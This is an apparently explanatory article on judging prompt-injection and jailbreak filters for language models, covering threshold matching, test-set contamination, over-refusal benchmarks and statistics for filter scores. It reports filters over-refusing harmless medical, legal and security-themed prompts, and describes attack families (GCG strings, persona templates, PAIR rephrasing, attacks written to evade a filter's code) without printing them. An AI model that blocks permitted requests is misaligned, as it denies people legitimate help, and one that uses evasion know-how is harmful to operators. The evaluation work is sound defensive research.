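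In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) applied this kind of rule to both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and a third filter. He set each threshold so that 99% of the harmless prompts in one collection scored below it, then kept it fixed for every other test set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) adds the fourth step by setting thresholds on one group of harmless prompts and measuring the false positive rate again on a separate group, for targets of 1% and 5%.

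The second harmless set matters because a threshold can fit chance features of the first. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of filters for AI agents, chose the 1% threshold on the same harmless texts it used for the evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this favours the filters, since an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

The false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless text tested. One filter in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) caught 98.4% of injections at a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary harmless inputs. On harmless inputs that resembled security topics, the lowest rate at which it still caught at least half of the attacks was 15.5%. Two filters with matching rates on ordinary instructions could therefore have very different rates on a programmers' help forum. Singh's harmless prompts are all ordinary instructions, so even a matched comparison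 on them would apply mainly to that kind of traffic.

A high AUC can't replace this test, as Meta's two versions of Prompt Guard showed. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found that several models separated attacks from harmless text reasonably well overall but performed poorly when allowed very few false alarms.

Matching false positive rates is easier with some commercial systems than others. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection* describes a filter that returns a score from 1 to 99 and lets customers choose the threshold. Low scores mean a likely attack, so a tester who assumes the opposite would block the wrong prompts. NeuralTrust's *Content security* describes three sensitivity presets instead of a numeric threshold. For each preset, a tester can still measure the false positive rate, adjust the new filter to match it, and compare recall.

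### FIE and Prompt Guard at different rates

Singh measured FIE at a false positive rate of 8% and Prompt Guard at 0%. These figures don't show which filter is better, because FIE has the higher recall and Prompt Guard has the lower false positive rate. Lowering Prompt Guard's threshold until it also flagged eight of the 100 harmless prompts would either raise its recall or leave it at 64.9%. Its recall on this set at a false positive rate of 8% is therefore between 64.9% and 100%.

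FIE might still win. To match FIE, Prompt Guard would have to catch 95 of the 99 attacks it missed while flagging no more than eight harmless prompts. That would be hard, and only the individual scores can show whether Prompt Guard would manage it.

An operator who can't accept an 8% false positive rate needs the opposite test, with FIE at a stricter setting. FIE's documented scanning function has no threshold option, but it returns a confidence between 0 and 1 with each verdict. A tester could raise the minimum confidence for counting a detection until the false positive rate fell to 1%, then count the attacks FIE still caught. Singh doesn't report such a test, and FIE's recall at that setting could be much lower than 98.6%. The test would also need more than 100 harmless prompts, since 1% of 100 is a single prompt.

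Two results need no matching if one filter has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate, because that filter is ahead on that test set at the settings used. Prompt Guard 2-86M (64.9% recall, 0% false positive rate) beats FIE v1.1 (53.5% recall, 2% false positive rate) on both measures. The smaller Prompt Guard also does slightly better than FIE v1.1. Both flagged 151 attacks, but the smaller Prompt Guard flagged one harmless prompt and FIE flagged two, a difference too small to mean much.

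Meta's own comparison with other makers is better on this point because it set all six detectors to reduce the agent's usefulness by the same amount, 3%. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. Meta's Prompt Guard 2-86M scored 81.2% on Meta's measure of attack prevention, against 22.2% for the best detector from another maker. The gap can't be explained by letting Meta's filter reduce usefulness more than the others, but Meta ran the test itself, so the result still needs independent confirmation.

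### Gate AI's partly matched comparison

Goehausen and Sousa copy their competitors' results, so they can adjust only Gate's threshold. They set it so that Gate's false positive rate on a dataset equals the competitor's published rate, then compare the scores. They admit that they choose this threshold on the same prompts they use to score Gate, and that this slightly overstates its performance.

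A new threshold can have a large effect. On BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in documents, Gate had an F1 of 80.2% at its general threshold, 7.8 points behind a competitor, JavelinGuard. With a threshold chosen for this dataset to match JavelinGuard's published false positive rate of 0%, Gate's F1 rose to 91.9%, 3.9 points ahead. Customers can't choose a threshold this way because they don't have labels for future traffic.

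The comparison with Lakera Guard covers seven datasets, but only two have matched false positive rates. On deepset's injections, at a rate of 0.7%, Gate's F1 was 88.7% and Lakera's was 82.3%. On ilion-bench, the scores were 83.9% and 80.9%, at a rate of 29.5% that few operators would tolerate. For three other datasets, the source of Lakera's scores gave no false positive rate, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1% for Gate. The last two contain only harmless prompts, so the score is the false positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa mark these exceptions clearly. Constellation Network writes in its announcement that Gate equals or beats Lakera on "every directly comparable row", but doesn't mention that there are only two such rows.

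Against other competitors, the preprint shows a matched result only where the new threshold improves Gate's score, a rule that Goehausen and Sousa disclose in a note under the table. On deepset's injections, the strongest competitor has an F1 of 88.0%, but the matched result compares Gate with Vigil, which has an F1 of 61.5%, and shows a lead of 30.2 points. Goehausen and Sousa write in the abstract that they retuned Gate's threshold for every external comparison, but they calculated Gate's ranks, including the eight first places that the company advertises, at the general threshold without matching.

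### ModernGuard's first place on the leaderboard

*Prompt Security Leaderboard* has no matching at all. It gives complete results for four filters.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 84.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 27.9% | 2.4% | 93.5% | 43.0% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 76.4% | 18.7% |
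| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 96.3% | 10.8% |

ModernGuard catches about three times as many attacks as Microsoft's filter and blocks nearly seven times as many harmless inputs. Among 10,000 harmless messages of the same kind, ModernGuard would block 1,630, Microsoft's filter 240 and Amazon's 30. The table doesn't show how the cloud services would do at a false positive rate of 16.3%, or how ModernGuard would do at 2.4%. It does support ranking Microsoft's filter above Google's without matching their false positive rates, because Microsoft's has higher recall and a lower false positive rate.

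The cloud services' very low recall might be due to weak detection, lenient settings or attacks they weren't designed to detect. Unit 42 measured much higher recall at the strictest settings, which suggests that the settings are worth checking, although it used different prompts and may have tested different services.

The leaderboard doesn't name the people who run it, so readers would need to ask whether GuardionAI tested its own product before treating the ranking as independent. Prompt Guard 2-86M is listed seventh, with dashes instead of scores. Three other filters also have a rank but no published result, so the positions of these four aren't evidence that they performed worse than the four above them.

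## Checking the test set

Matching false positive rates makes a comparison fair to both filters, but the result still depends on the prompts in the test. Singh, for example, later found about half of JailbreakBench, the source of his 282 attacks, in FIE's own training data. A reader can judge a test set by asking five questions in this order:

1. Can outsiders see the prompts?
2. Who wrote them, and who labelled them as attacks or as harmless?
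3. Did any of them enter the data used to build the filter?
4. Do the attacks still work on current models?
5. Are the harmless prompts hard enough to expose over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones?

### Who wrote and labelled the prompts

If the prompts are public, the quickest way to check the labels is to read a few dozen prompts at random, because the scores don't show which labels are wrong. In *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)*, the package page for FIE version 1.18.0, Singh reports that several popular collections of "harmful" prompts include requests for financial, legal or health advice. Companies may restrict such advice for fear of liability, but the requests are harmless. Counting them as attacks lowers the measured recall of a filter that correctly lets them through, and training on them as attacks teaches a filter to block ordinary users'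 requests.

Developers who write their own tests know what their filters can detect. Singh's page for version 1.9.0, *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)*, lists a 100% pass rate on a suite of 57 "unknown" prompts. He marked 13 of them "ANY", which means FIE can pass without blocking them, so at most 44 tested detection. Developers rerun such a suite after each change and normally fix the code until everything passes. A perfect score shows that the old cases still work, but it is a poor estimate of recall on new attacks.

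If the prompts are secret, readers can still expect to learn how many there are, where they came from and what rule the testers used to label them.

### How test prompts get into the training data

Contamination means that test items, or near copies of them, are in the data used to build the filter. It inflates the score because the filter has already learned the right answer for those items.

Exact copies are the simplest case. They can occur when a developer trains on several public collections of attacks and one of them includes JailbreakBench prompts. Near copies differ from the original in a name, a few words or the language. They also occur when someone wraps one persona template around a hundred requests and splits the resulting prompts randomly between the training and test data, which puts the template in both.

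Shared sources are harder to notice than shared prompts. Two collections can have no prompt in common and still come from the same forum, game or generating program. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) merged Mosscap and Gandalf, two collections of attempts to extract a password, because both used the same instructions to the model. A classifier trained on one and tested on the other could have recognised the attacks by those instructions.

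*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. Keeping a test set private only prevents its items from being copied. It doesn't help if the training data contains the documents the items were based on, or many other items built on the same pattern. A system can also pick up answers during the test itself, which a safety filter could do by storing verdicts. FIE version 1.18.0, for example, can save fingerprints of confirmed attacks and check later prompts against them. If a tester confirmed its verdicts and then reran the same prompts, the second score could be too high.

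### Searching for copies

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Identical texts always give the same string, and changing a single letter gives a different string. To find exact copies, a developer standardizes capitals and spacing, hashes every training and test prompt, and lists the hashes that occur in both sets.

Hashing misses near copies. A common measure for those is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. Adding "running" before "Python" in the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" gives a text that shares seven of eight words with the original, a similarity of 0.88. "What is the best way to stop a Python program?" asks for almost the same thing but shares only two of fifteen words with the original, a similarity of 0.13. A developer who treated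 everything above 0.75 as a near copy would catch the first variant and miss the second.

*securecode audit fixes* used that cut-off to audit a collection of secure-coding examples on Hugging Face. The collection's maintainers grouped similar examples into families and kept each family entirely in either the training data or the test set. Measured with that cut-off, the contaminated share of the test set fell from 11.6% to zero.

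A developer can look for reworded prompts by comparing sentence embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. Prompts that merely share a topic can also have similar embeddings, so someone has to choose a cut-off and read the borderline pairs. The search is worthwhile because reworded prompts are enough to inflate a score. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4, and a search for copied phrases missed the rephrased questions.

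All these searches need the training data. Nobody outside Meta can check how much of JailbreakBench went into Prompt Guard 2, the baseline in Singh's comparison, so contamination may have raised its score as well as FIE's. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an entry, which is the correct one in this case. They also reviewed 41 evaluation documents and found that none dealt with all five routes of contamination that they distinguish. Their two coders often disagreed on the details, though, so the review gives only a rough picture of current practice.

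### Holding out whole datasets

Even if no test prompt is a copy of a training prompt, a filter can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is an attack. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't expose this. The developer mixes all the prompts, divides them into perhaps five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test. Because the prompts were mixed first, every test part contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts.

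Fomin compared this method with a stricter one, in which he held out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest, and tested on the one held out. His 18 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This means that when a malicious prompt was paired with a harmless one, the harmless prompt scored higher 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. With three other models, the AUC fell by 0.080, 0.154 and 0.165.

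Six of the datasets came with an official test portion, which gives a second comparison for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test portion | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
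| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns come from different samples of each dataset, so the differences between them are approximate. These differences vary too much for a developer to get a reliable score by subtracting ten points from a cross-validated one.

The make-up of the datasets explains part of the loss. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies the dataset, such as the layout of an e-mail, also reveals the label. A second classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from in 89.1% of cases. Yet accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed attacks and harmless prompts. Copied attacks can't be the cause, because the only duplicates Fomin found across datasets were harmless prompts. He also tried seven known methods for making a classifier less dependent on its datasets, and the best improved accuracy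 by 0.7 points.

Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, and tested classifiers he had trained himself, so we can't assume the gap he found would be the same size for FIE or a commercial system. *Prompt-Injection Classification*, an individual's project, reports the same pattern in a detector that did very well on the kind of direct injections it had trained on but generalised poorly to other families of attack.

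Only someone who can retrain a filter can hold out a dataset in this way. Goehausen and Sousa list the method among their checks of Gate AI, along with a search for near copies across sources. An outsider can approximate this by testing the finished filter on a dataset that appeared after its release. Several datasets are better than one, because a filter's results can vary widely between them. In Fomin's tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught 100% of the attempts to extract a password, 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 37.3% of the injections hidden in e-mails and other data.

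### Young's public and new prompts

Young tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young writes that all ten filters did worse on the new prompts, although his table of these results lists nine. He suggests that the leading filters may have been trained on public test prompts.

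Part of the difference comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a filter that is better at passing harmless prompts than at catching attacks would lose accuracy on the new set even if the attacks were equally hard. Young doesn't give recall for each group, but his other figures narrow it down. The last two columns show ranges because he doesn't report how each filter handled the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

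| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks caught, public | Attacks caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |

Qwen3Guard's fall is real, since it caught about nine in ten public attacks but only about a third of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught roughly half of both, so the mix of prompts alone could account for its 6.5-point gap. That consistency doesn't make it the better filter, because it answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and Young's software apparently found no clear verdict for more than a third of the attacks.

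Contamination is only one possible reason for Qwen3Guard's fall, because the new attacks were also of a different kind. Many of the public prompts are openly harmful requests, while Young's new ones use a professional setting. In one of his examples, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a database. The request could come from an impostor or an actual supplier, and a filter built to detect harmful content might reasonably let it pass. Across all the filters, 96.8% of verdicts on prompts with a business setting were wrong, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% in the JailbreakBench categories.

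Fomin's results show that a difference in the kind of request can produce a large gap in scores without contamination. With each dataset held out of training in turn, his classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, a gap of 48 points between two public lists of harmful requests. The ranking of Young's filters doesn't settle whether contamination caused their drops either. The filters with the highest public scores tended to lose the most, as contamination would predict, but lower-scoring filters also had less room to fall, since a filter that starts at 56% can't lose 57 points.

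Young acknowledges that he can't prove contamination and that writing the prompts himself may have favoured attacks he expected to succeed. His annotators agreed closely on the labels, but he withheld the detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge their difficulty.

A better test would reword the public prompts so that each still made the same request just as openly, then run both versions. If Qwen3Guard failed on the reworded prompts, it had probably learned the wording of the originals. If its score stayed about the same, Young's new prompts were simply harder for it. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding on such changes before scoring, then reporting both results. Until someone runs this test, Young's study is good evidence that a high score on public prompts doesn't predict recall on requests in a professional setting, but weak evidence that Qwen3Guard's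 developers trained on the test set.

### Singh's audit of FIE's training data

Singh had his own filter's training data, so he could look for leaks directly. On the *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)* page for version 1.18.0, he reports that the training data contained 52.5% of JailbreakBench and 67.5% of AdvBench. He retrained FIE without the leaked prompts, stopped using AdvBench to measure recall, and published new figures. Recall on JailbreakBench was 91.8%, down from the 98.6% he had announced in May.

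The 6.8 points between those figures don't measure the effect of contamination, because Singh changed the filter and the test as well. Results by type of attack make this clear:

| JailbreakBench attacks | FIE v1.2, before the audit | FIE v1.18.0, after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (added strings of characters) | 99.0% | 73.7% |
| JBC (persona templates) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PAIR (rephrased requests) | 96.3% | 100.0% |
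| All | 98.6% | 91.8% |

The whole loss is in GCG attacks. The older *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)* page reports that FIE caught 96% of those before Singh added the PAIR classifier, so leaked examples in that classifier's training data can't explain most of the original GCG score. Singh may have changed the GCG scanner as FIE grew from six layers to twelve. The test also shrank, since the new GCG rate of 73.7% isn't possible with 100 prompts. The smallest test that matches all four new rates has 61 prompts, 19 of them GCG. To isolate the effect of the leak, Singh would have to train one version with the leaked prompts and one without, then test both on those prompts.

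The size of the leak is also hard to interpret. The page doesn't define how similar two prompts had to be to count as a match. It gives the leak as 52.5% without a total, and that figure fits both 148 of the 282 attack prompts and 105 of JailbreakBench's 200 underlying requests. Singh doesn't say which version's training data he examined, so readers can't be sure that the classifier in v1.2 was trained on half of the test.

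Besides the contamination problem, FIE did poorly on attacks written to evade it. In *My 11-Layer LLM Defense Looked Amazing on Benchmarks. Reality Had Other Plans*, Singh describes UnknownBench, a set of 200 new attacks he wrote to avoid every keyword and rule in FIE's code. An 11-layer version of FIE caught 14.5% of them, and its trained classifier alone caught 11%, so the other ten layers together added seven prompts. Singh consulted the code while writing the attacks, so the result is closer to FIE's recall against attackers who have studied it than to its recall on typical attacks. It is still useful to anyone considering the filter, because FIE is open source and attackers can read the code too.

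Singh then trained the classifier on the attacks that FIE had missed and reported a recall of 96.25% on "novel" attacks. But by then most of UnknownBench was training data. The post doesn't identify the prompts used to calculate the new figure. They can't have been the full set of 200, because 96.25% of 200 is 192.5.

All of this is self-reported, like the original claim. But Singh had little to gain from inventing a leak that cast doubt on his best result, and he published the script he used to find it, so others can repeat the search if they can get the training data. His write-ups contain small errors that don't change the overall result. He gives an average recall of 85.8% for four benchmarks after the audit, but his figures for them (91.8%, 82.2%, 89.7% and 75.2%) average 84.7%. For UnknownBench he counts 169 missed attacks, but a recall of 14.5% would leave 171.

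### Do the attacks still work?

A filter gets credit for flagging an attack even if the model behind it would have refused the request. None of Singh's 282 attacks worked on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, and newer models may resist them too. Some of Young's public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023.

Old attacks still have some value in a test, because an operator may run a small or poorly aligned model that is still vulnerable to them, and even a failed attempt can alert the operator to a hostile user. But a recall of 98.6% on attacks that no longer work doesn't show that the filter prevents any harm. Attackers tailor GCG strings to specific models, so it isn't surprising when the strings fail on a different model.

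To measure the added protection, a tester would first send the attacks to the model the filter is meant to protect, with the filter switched off, and check which answers are harmful. The tester could then report the filter's recall on the attacks that succeeded alongside its recall on the whole set. No attacks succeeded in Singh's experiment, so recall on successful attacks can't be calculated. Having people read a sample of the answers would also help, in case his judge model missed some harmful ones.

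### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Few of the everyday instructions in Singh's original test resemble attacks, so they tell us little about over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard are designed to test for it, with safe prompts that look harmful because of their words or subject, like the earlier question about killing a Python process. Singh ran FIE on both after his audit.

| Harmless prompts | What Singh tested | Share flagged |
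|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions (Stanford Alpaca) | FIE v1.2 | 8.0% |
| Prompts like those in the training data | PAIR classifier, fifth version | 4% |
| Medical, legal, coding and general prompts | PAIR classifier, fifth version | 41.5% |
| The same four areas | PAIR classifier, sixth version | 9.1% |
| Safe prompts in XSTest | FIE, page for v1.18.0 | 53.6% |
| Safe prompts in OR-Bench-hard | FIE, page for v1.18.0 | 90.4% |

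The second and third rows show the same problem that Fomin found. The classifier looked safe to use on harmless prompts resembling its training data, but on other subjects it flagged 71.2% of medical prompts and 67.5% of legal ones. When Singh retrained it on a more balanced set of subjects, without changing its design, those rates fell to 0.0% and 27.5%.

Both collections in the last two rows consist of difficult cases, so those rows don't estimate how many ordinary users FIE would block. If one harmless message in 50 looked like those in OR-Bench-hard and FIE flagged 9% of the rest, it would block about 11% of harmless messages. The share could be far higher on a service where people often ask about poisons, drugs or computer security for good reasons. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this, because FIE assigned high confidence to nearly half of its false positives, and Singh found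 no setting that combined high recall with low over-refusal.

Singh argues that the whole field has this problem, regardless of model size, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a much larger filter with 20 billion parameters, flagged 80% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench-hard. One other filter is little evidence for a claim about a whole field. The larger filter also did better on XSTest, as Singh acknowledges. Mozilla.ai, in *gpt oss safeguard*, measured its false positive rate on XSTest at 10%, compared with 53.6% for FIE. The two tests may have used different releases of XSTest and different software, but those differences would need to have a large effect to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

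The difficult prompts should match the filter's task. XSTest suits a filter for harmful content, while a filter for prompt injection should be tested on harmless texts that contain words common in injections, such as those in NotInject. On the hosting site FriendliAI, the model card for the injection filter Jataayu reports 11 false alarms on NotInject, or 96.8% correct verdicts. The developers did not use NotInject to set the threshold, so their self-reported figure is more informative than Singh's 4%.

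### Secret test sets

A company can keep its test out of other developers' training data by not publishing it. Lakera, the maker of Lakera Guard, does this with its Prompt Injection Test (PINT). The test's 3,007 English inputs include injections from public datasets and Lakera's own database, real messages to chatbots, public documents, and harmless texts with words or patterns common in injections. Lakera publishes the test software and invites researchers to ask for access to the data.

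Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their scores rise without any improvement on new attacks. FIE's training data shows how easily this happens. Secrecy helps prevent this. It also keeps working attacks away from people who would use them, which is why Young withheld his templates.

When a test set is private, outsiders can't check the labels, look for near copies or judge whether the harmless prompts are hard. With PINT, they have to trust Lakera, which tests its own product on it. Lakera promises never to train Lakera Guard "directly" on the inputs, but that wording doesn't rule out training on near copies or on other attacks from the same internal database. Privacy also does little to protect the part of PINT that comes from public datasets, because any developer may have trained on the originals.

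A neutral host can reduce the need for trust by keeping the prompts and running every filter itself. The host should not sell a filter or have financial ties to a company that does. Artificial Analysis, for example, compares many filters under one procedure and shows over-refusal separately, but it made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops filters. The comparison also uses public prompt collections, including XSTest, so developers may have trained some filters on them.

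Publishing a random sample lets readers check the labels and difficulty. For PINT, 150 inputs would be about 5% of the total. The host should drop the published prompts from later scoring, because developers can then train on them. Readers also need some assurance that the host didn't pick the 150 cleanest examples.

The host can use hashes to show that the test set was fixed in advance. Before testing any filter, the host adds a different random string to each prompt and its label, hashes the result and publishes the numbered list of hashes. The random strings stop outsiders from confirming guesses about the prompts. If the hashed text left out the labels, the host could change them after seeing the results. After the test, someone else chooses 150 numbers at random, and the host releases those prompts with their labels and random strings. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and confirm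 that the host had fixed these prompts and labels beforehand.

A lone developer can use a simpler version by posting one hash of the whole test file before the first run and releasing the file afterwards. PyPI, the site that distributes FIE, lists a hash for every release file so that users can verify their downloads. A matching hash proves that the developer didn't remove awkward prompts after seeing the scores. The filter may still have been trained on the test prompts, so the developer also has to search the training data for copies.

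## Checking the arithmetic, the sample size and the number of runs

Even with clean prompts and fair thresholds, a score can be misleading if the developer miscounted, tested few prompts or reported only one lucky run. Readers can check much of this with a calculator.

### Can the percentage come from the count?

In a test with n prompts, the possible scores are 100/n percentage points apart. On 200 prompts, every score is a multiple of 0.5%, so a score of 70.3% is impossible. Psychologists apply the same check to averages in published papers and call it the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Passing this check proves little, because an invented percentage with one decimal place would pass about 28% of the time on 282 prompts and always on 1,000 or more.

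Singh's figures for FIE v1.2 all fit whole numbers of prompts except one, which he seems to have cut off instead of rounding. Later, in *My 11-Layer LLM Defense Looked Amazing on Benchmarks. Reality Had Other Plans*, he counts 169 misses on UnknownBench's 200 prompts, which would make FIE's recall 15.5%, not the 14.5% he reports. The 96.25% he reports after retraining doesn't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 200. The smallest set that allows it has 80 attacks, 77 of them caught. If those 80 came from UnknownBench, at least 49 had also been in the training data, because Singh retrained on the 169 misses, leaving only 31 others.

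The post omits the retrained classifier's false positive rate, but PyPI (2026) gives it as 14.67% in its description of FIE version 1.11.0, released on 2 June. The smallest count that fits this rate is 11 false alarms out of 75. The post gives a precision of 97.22% and an F1 of 0.967, which don't fit 77 catches and 11 false alarms.

| | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
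|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's figures | 96.25% | 14.67% | 97.22% | 0.967 |
| Smallest counts for the two rates | 77 of 80 | 11 of 75 | 87.5% | 0.917 |
| Smallest counts for all four figures | 385 of 400 | 11 of 75 | 97.22% | 0.967 |

Singh may have used 400 attacks, twice as many as UnknownBench contains. Or he may have tested 80 and counted each one five times. In training he gave the missed attacks five times the normal weight, and if his script also applied that weight in scoring, 77 of 80 would become 385 of 400. This is only a guess, but it matters because the precision without the extra weight would be 87.5%. The real denominators may be in the paper that Singh cites in the post, which is on Zenodo, a research repository.

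Readers can also calculate the recall that the developer left out from the precision and F1, because recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1). Singh introduces the 11-layer version with a precision of 97.5% and an F1 of 0.787 on 2,006 prompts from standard benchmarks. That gives a recall of about 66%, so the version he had thought "solid" missed about a third of the attacks before he wrote any new ones. For the classifier before retraining, he lists a precision of 97.2%, an F1 of 0.808 and a recall on novel attacks of 8% to 24%. With that precision and recall, F1 would be between 0.15 and 0.38. The F1 must therefore come from an easier test than the recall, and the scores of 0.808 and 0.967 that he presents as an improvement may come from two different test sets.

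### How much the score depends on the sample

FIE's recall would have been slightly different on another 282 attacks of the same kind, and a confidence interval estimates how different. If many testers each drew a random sample and calculated a 95% interval from it, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true recall.

The Wilson interval works well for percentages, including those close to 0% or 100%. For k successes in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

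- centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)
- half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

For FIE's 278 of 282, the interval is centred on 279.92 / 285.84, or 97.9%, with a half-width of 1.5 percentage points, so it runs from 96.4% to 99.4%.

| Result | Count | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIE v1.2, recall | 278 of 282 | 98.6% | 96.4% to 99.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2-86M, recall | 183 of 282 | 64.9% | 59.2% to 70.2% |
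| FIE v1.2, false positive rate | 8 of 100 | 8.0% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2-86M, false positive rate | 0 of 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 3.7% |

The two recall intervals are far apart. FIE's false positive rate is much less certain, because it was measured on only 100 harmless prompts. An operator who expects FIE to block 8% of harmless messages could see it block nearly twice that many.

Small samples can also make a difference look meaningful when it isn't. Young gives a margin of error of ±8.2 points for his 145 new prompts, so chance alone could have produced Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point loss on them, or made a larger loss look that small.

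### What zero errors in 100 prompts can show

The textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for Prompt Guard's false positive rate. The filter had no false positives in the sample, so the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%. But 100 prompts can't prove that the filter never blocks a harmless prompt.

The rule of three is a quick way to correct a result of zero errors. If a test of n prompts finds none, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. If Prompt Guard wrongly flags a share p of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of 100 is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. At a higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one false alarm. Prompt Guard flagged none of the 100, so its true rate is probably below 3%, or fewer than 300 false alarms per 10,000 harmless messages. The Wilson limit of 3.7% is a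 little higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each side.

Perfect scores on attacks work the same way, but only if the test prompts resemble the ones the filter will face later. On the *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)* page for version 1.9.0, Singh reports a perfect score on his own suite. At most 44 prompts in that suite tested detection, so the rule of three would put the share of missed attacks below 3/44, or 6.8%, and recall above 93%. PyPI dates that version to 27 May 2026, and within about a week Singh had measured a recall of 14.5% on UnknownBench. The arithmetic was correct, but the rule assumes a random sample, and the suite wasn't one.

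### McNemar's test for two filters on the same prompts

Both filters in Singh's comparison received the same prompts, so a reader can use McNemar's test, which is more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals. The test ignores every prompt on which the filters agree, because those prompts can't show which filter is better. It uses only b, the number of attacks that FIE alone flagged, and c, the number that Prompt Guard alone flagged. If the filters were equally good, b and c should be about equal, and the test statistic, (b − c)² / (b + c), would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

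Singh's tables don't give b and c, but the totals are enough to set a lower limit:

1. FIE flagged 95 more attacks than Prompt Guard, so b − c = 95 whatever the results on individual prompts.
2. FIE missed only four attacks. Prompt Guard can't have caught more than those four on its own, so c is between 0 and 4.
3. With c = 0, b is 95 and the statistic is 95² / 95 = 95. With c = 4, b is 99 and the statistic is 95² / 103 = 87.6.

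The statistic is therefore at least 87.6, far above 3.84. Prompt Guard flagged no harmless prompts and FIE flagged eight, so an exact calculation is possible for the false positives. If each false positive were equally likely to come from either filter, the probability that all eight came from the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%, so FIE's higher false positive rate is probably real too.

Comparing two filters prompt by prompt can reveal a difference that their separate intervals hide. Young reports an accuracy of 85.3% for Qwen3Guard-8B (interval 83.4% to 87.1%) and 82.8% for WildGuard-7B (interval 80.8% to 84.8%). The intervals overlap, but by McNemar's test, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. This can only be right if the two filters disagreed on at most about 120 of the 1,445 prompts, which anyone with Young's raw results could check.

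### Prompts that share a goal

These calculations treat Singh's prompts as independent, but many of them share a goal. JailbreakBench applies its attack methods to a list of 100 harmful goals, so his 282 attacks cover at most 100 goals. A filter that recognises one goal may catch all three attacks based on it. If so, the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated uncertainty.

In the worst case, prompts that share a goal count as a single observation, which reduces the sample from 282 to 100. FIE's interval then widens to between 93.9% and 99.7%, and Prompt Guard's to between 55.1% and 73.5%. The intervals still do not overlap, and the McNemar statistic is still 31 after dividing by 2.82, the average number of prompts per goal. Chance in the choice of prompts therefore does not explain FIE's higher score. The serious doubts concern the leaked training data and the unmatched thresholds.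 More prompts from the same source would narrow the intervals but would not fix either problem.

Shared attack methods also limit what the result shows. If all 100 persona attacks use the same template, catching them all is closer to one independent success than to 100. The set covers only three methods, so no confidence interval calculated from it can estimate recall on a fourth.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this problem in February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates benchmark accuracy, the score on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider group of questions that the set represents. FIE's benchmark accuracy has almost no uncertainty, since a fixed program should flag the same 278 prompts again. A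 buyer wants to know its generalized accuracy, which needs the interval. NIST points out that evaluators often publish a plain average without making clear which accuracy they mean. It compares such averages with generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. These models are useful for a large evaluation, but counts and Wilson intervals are enough for a post about 382 prompts.

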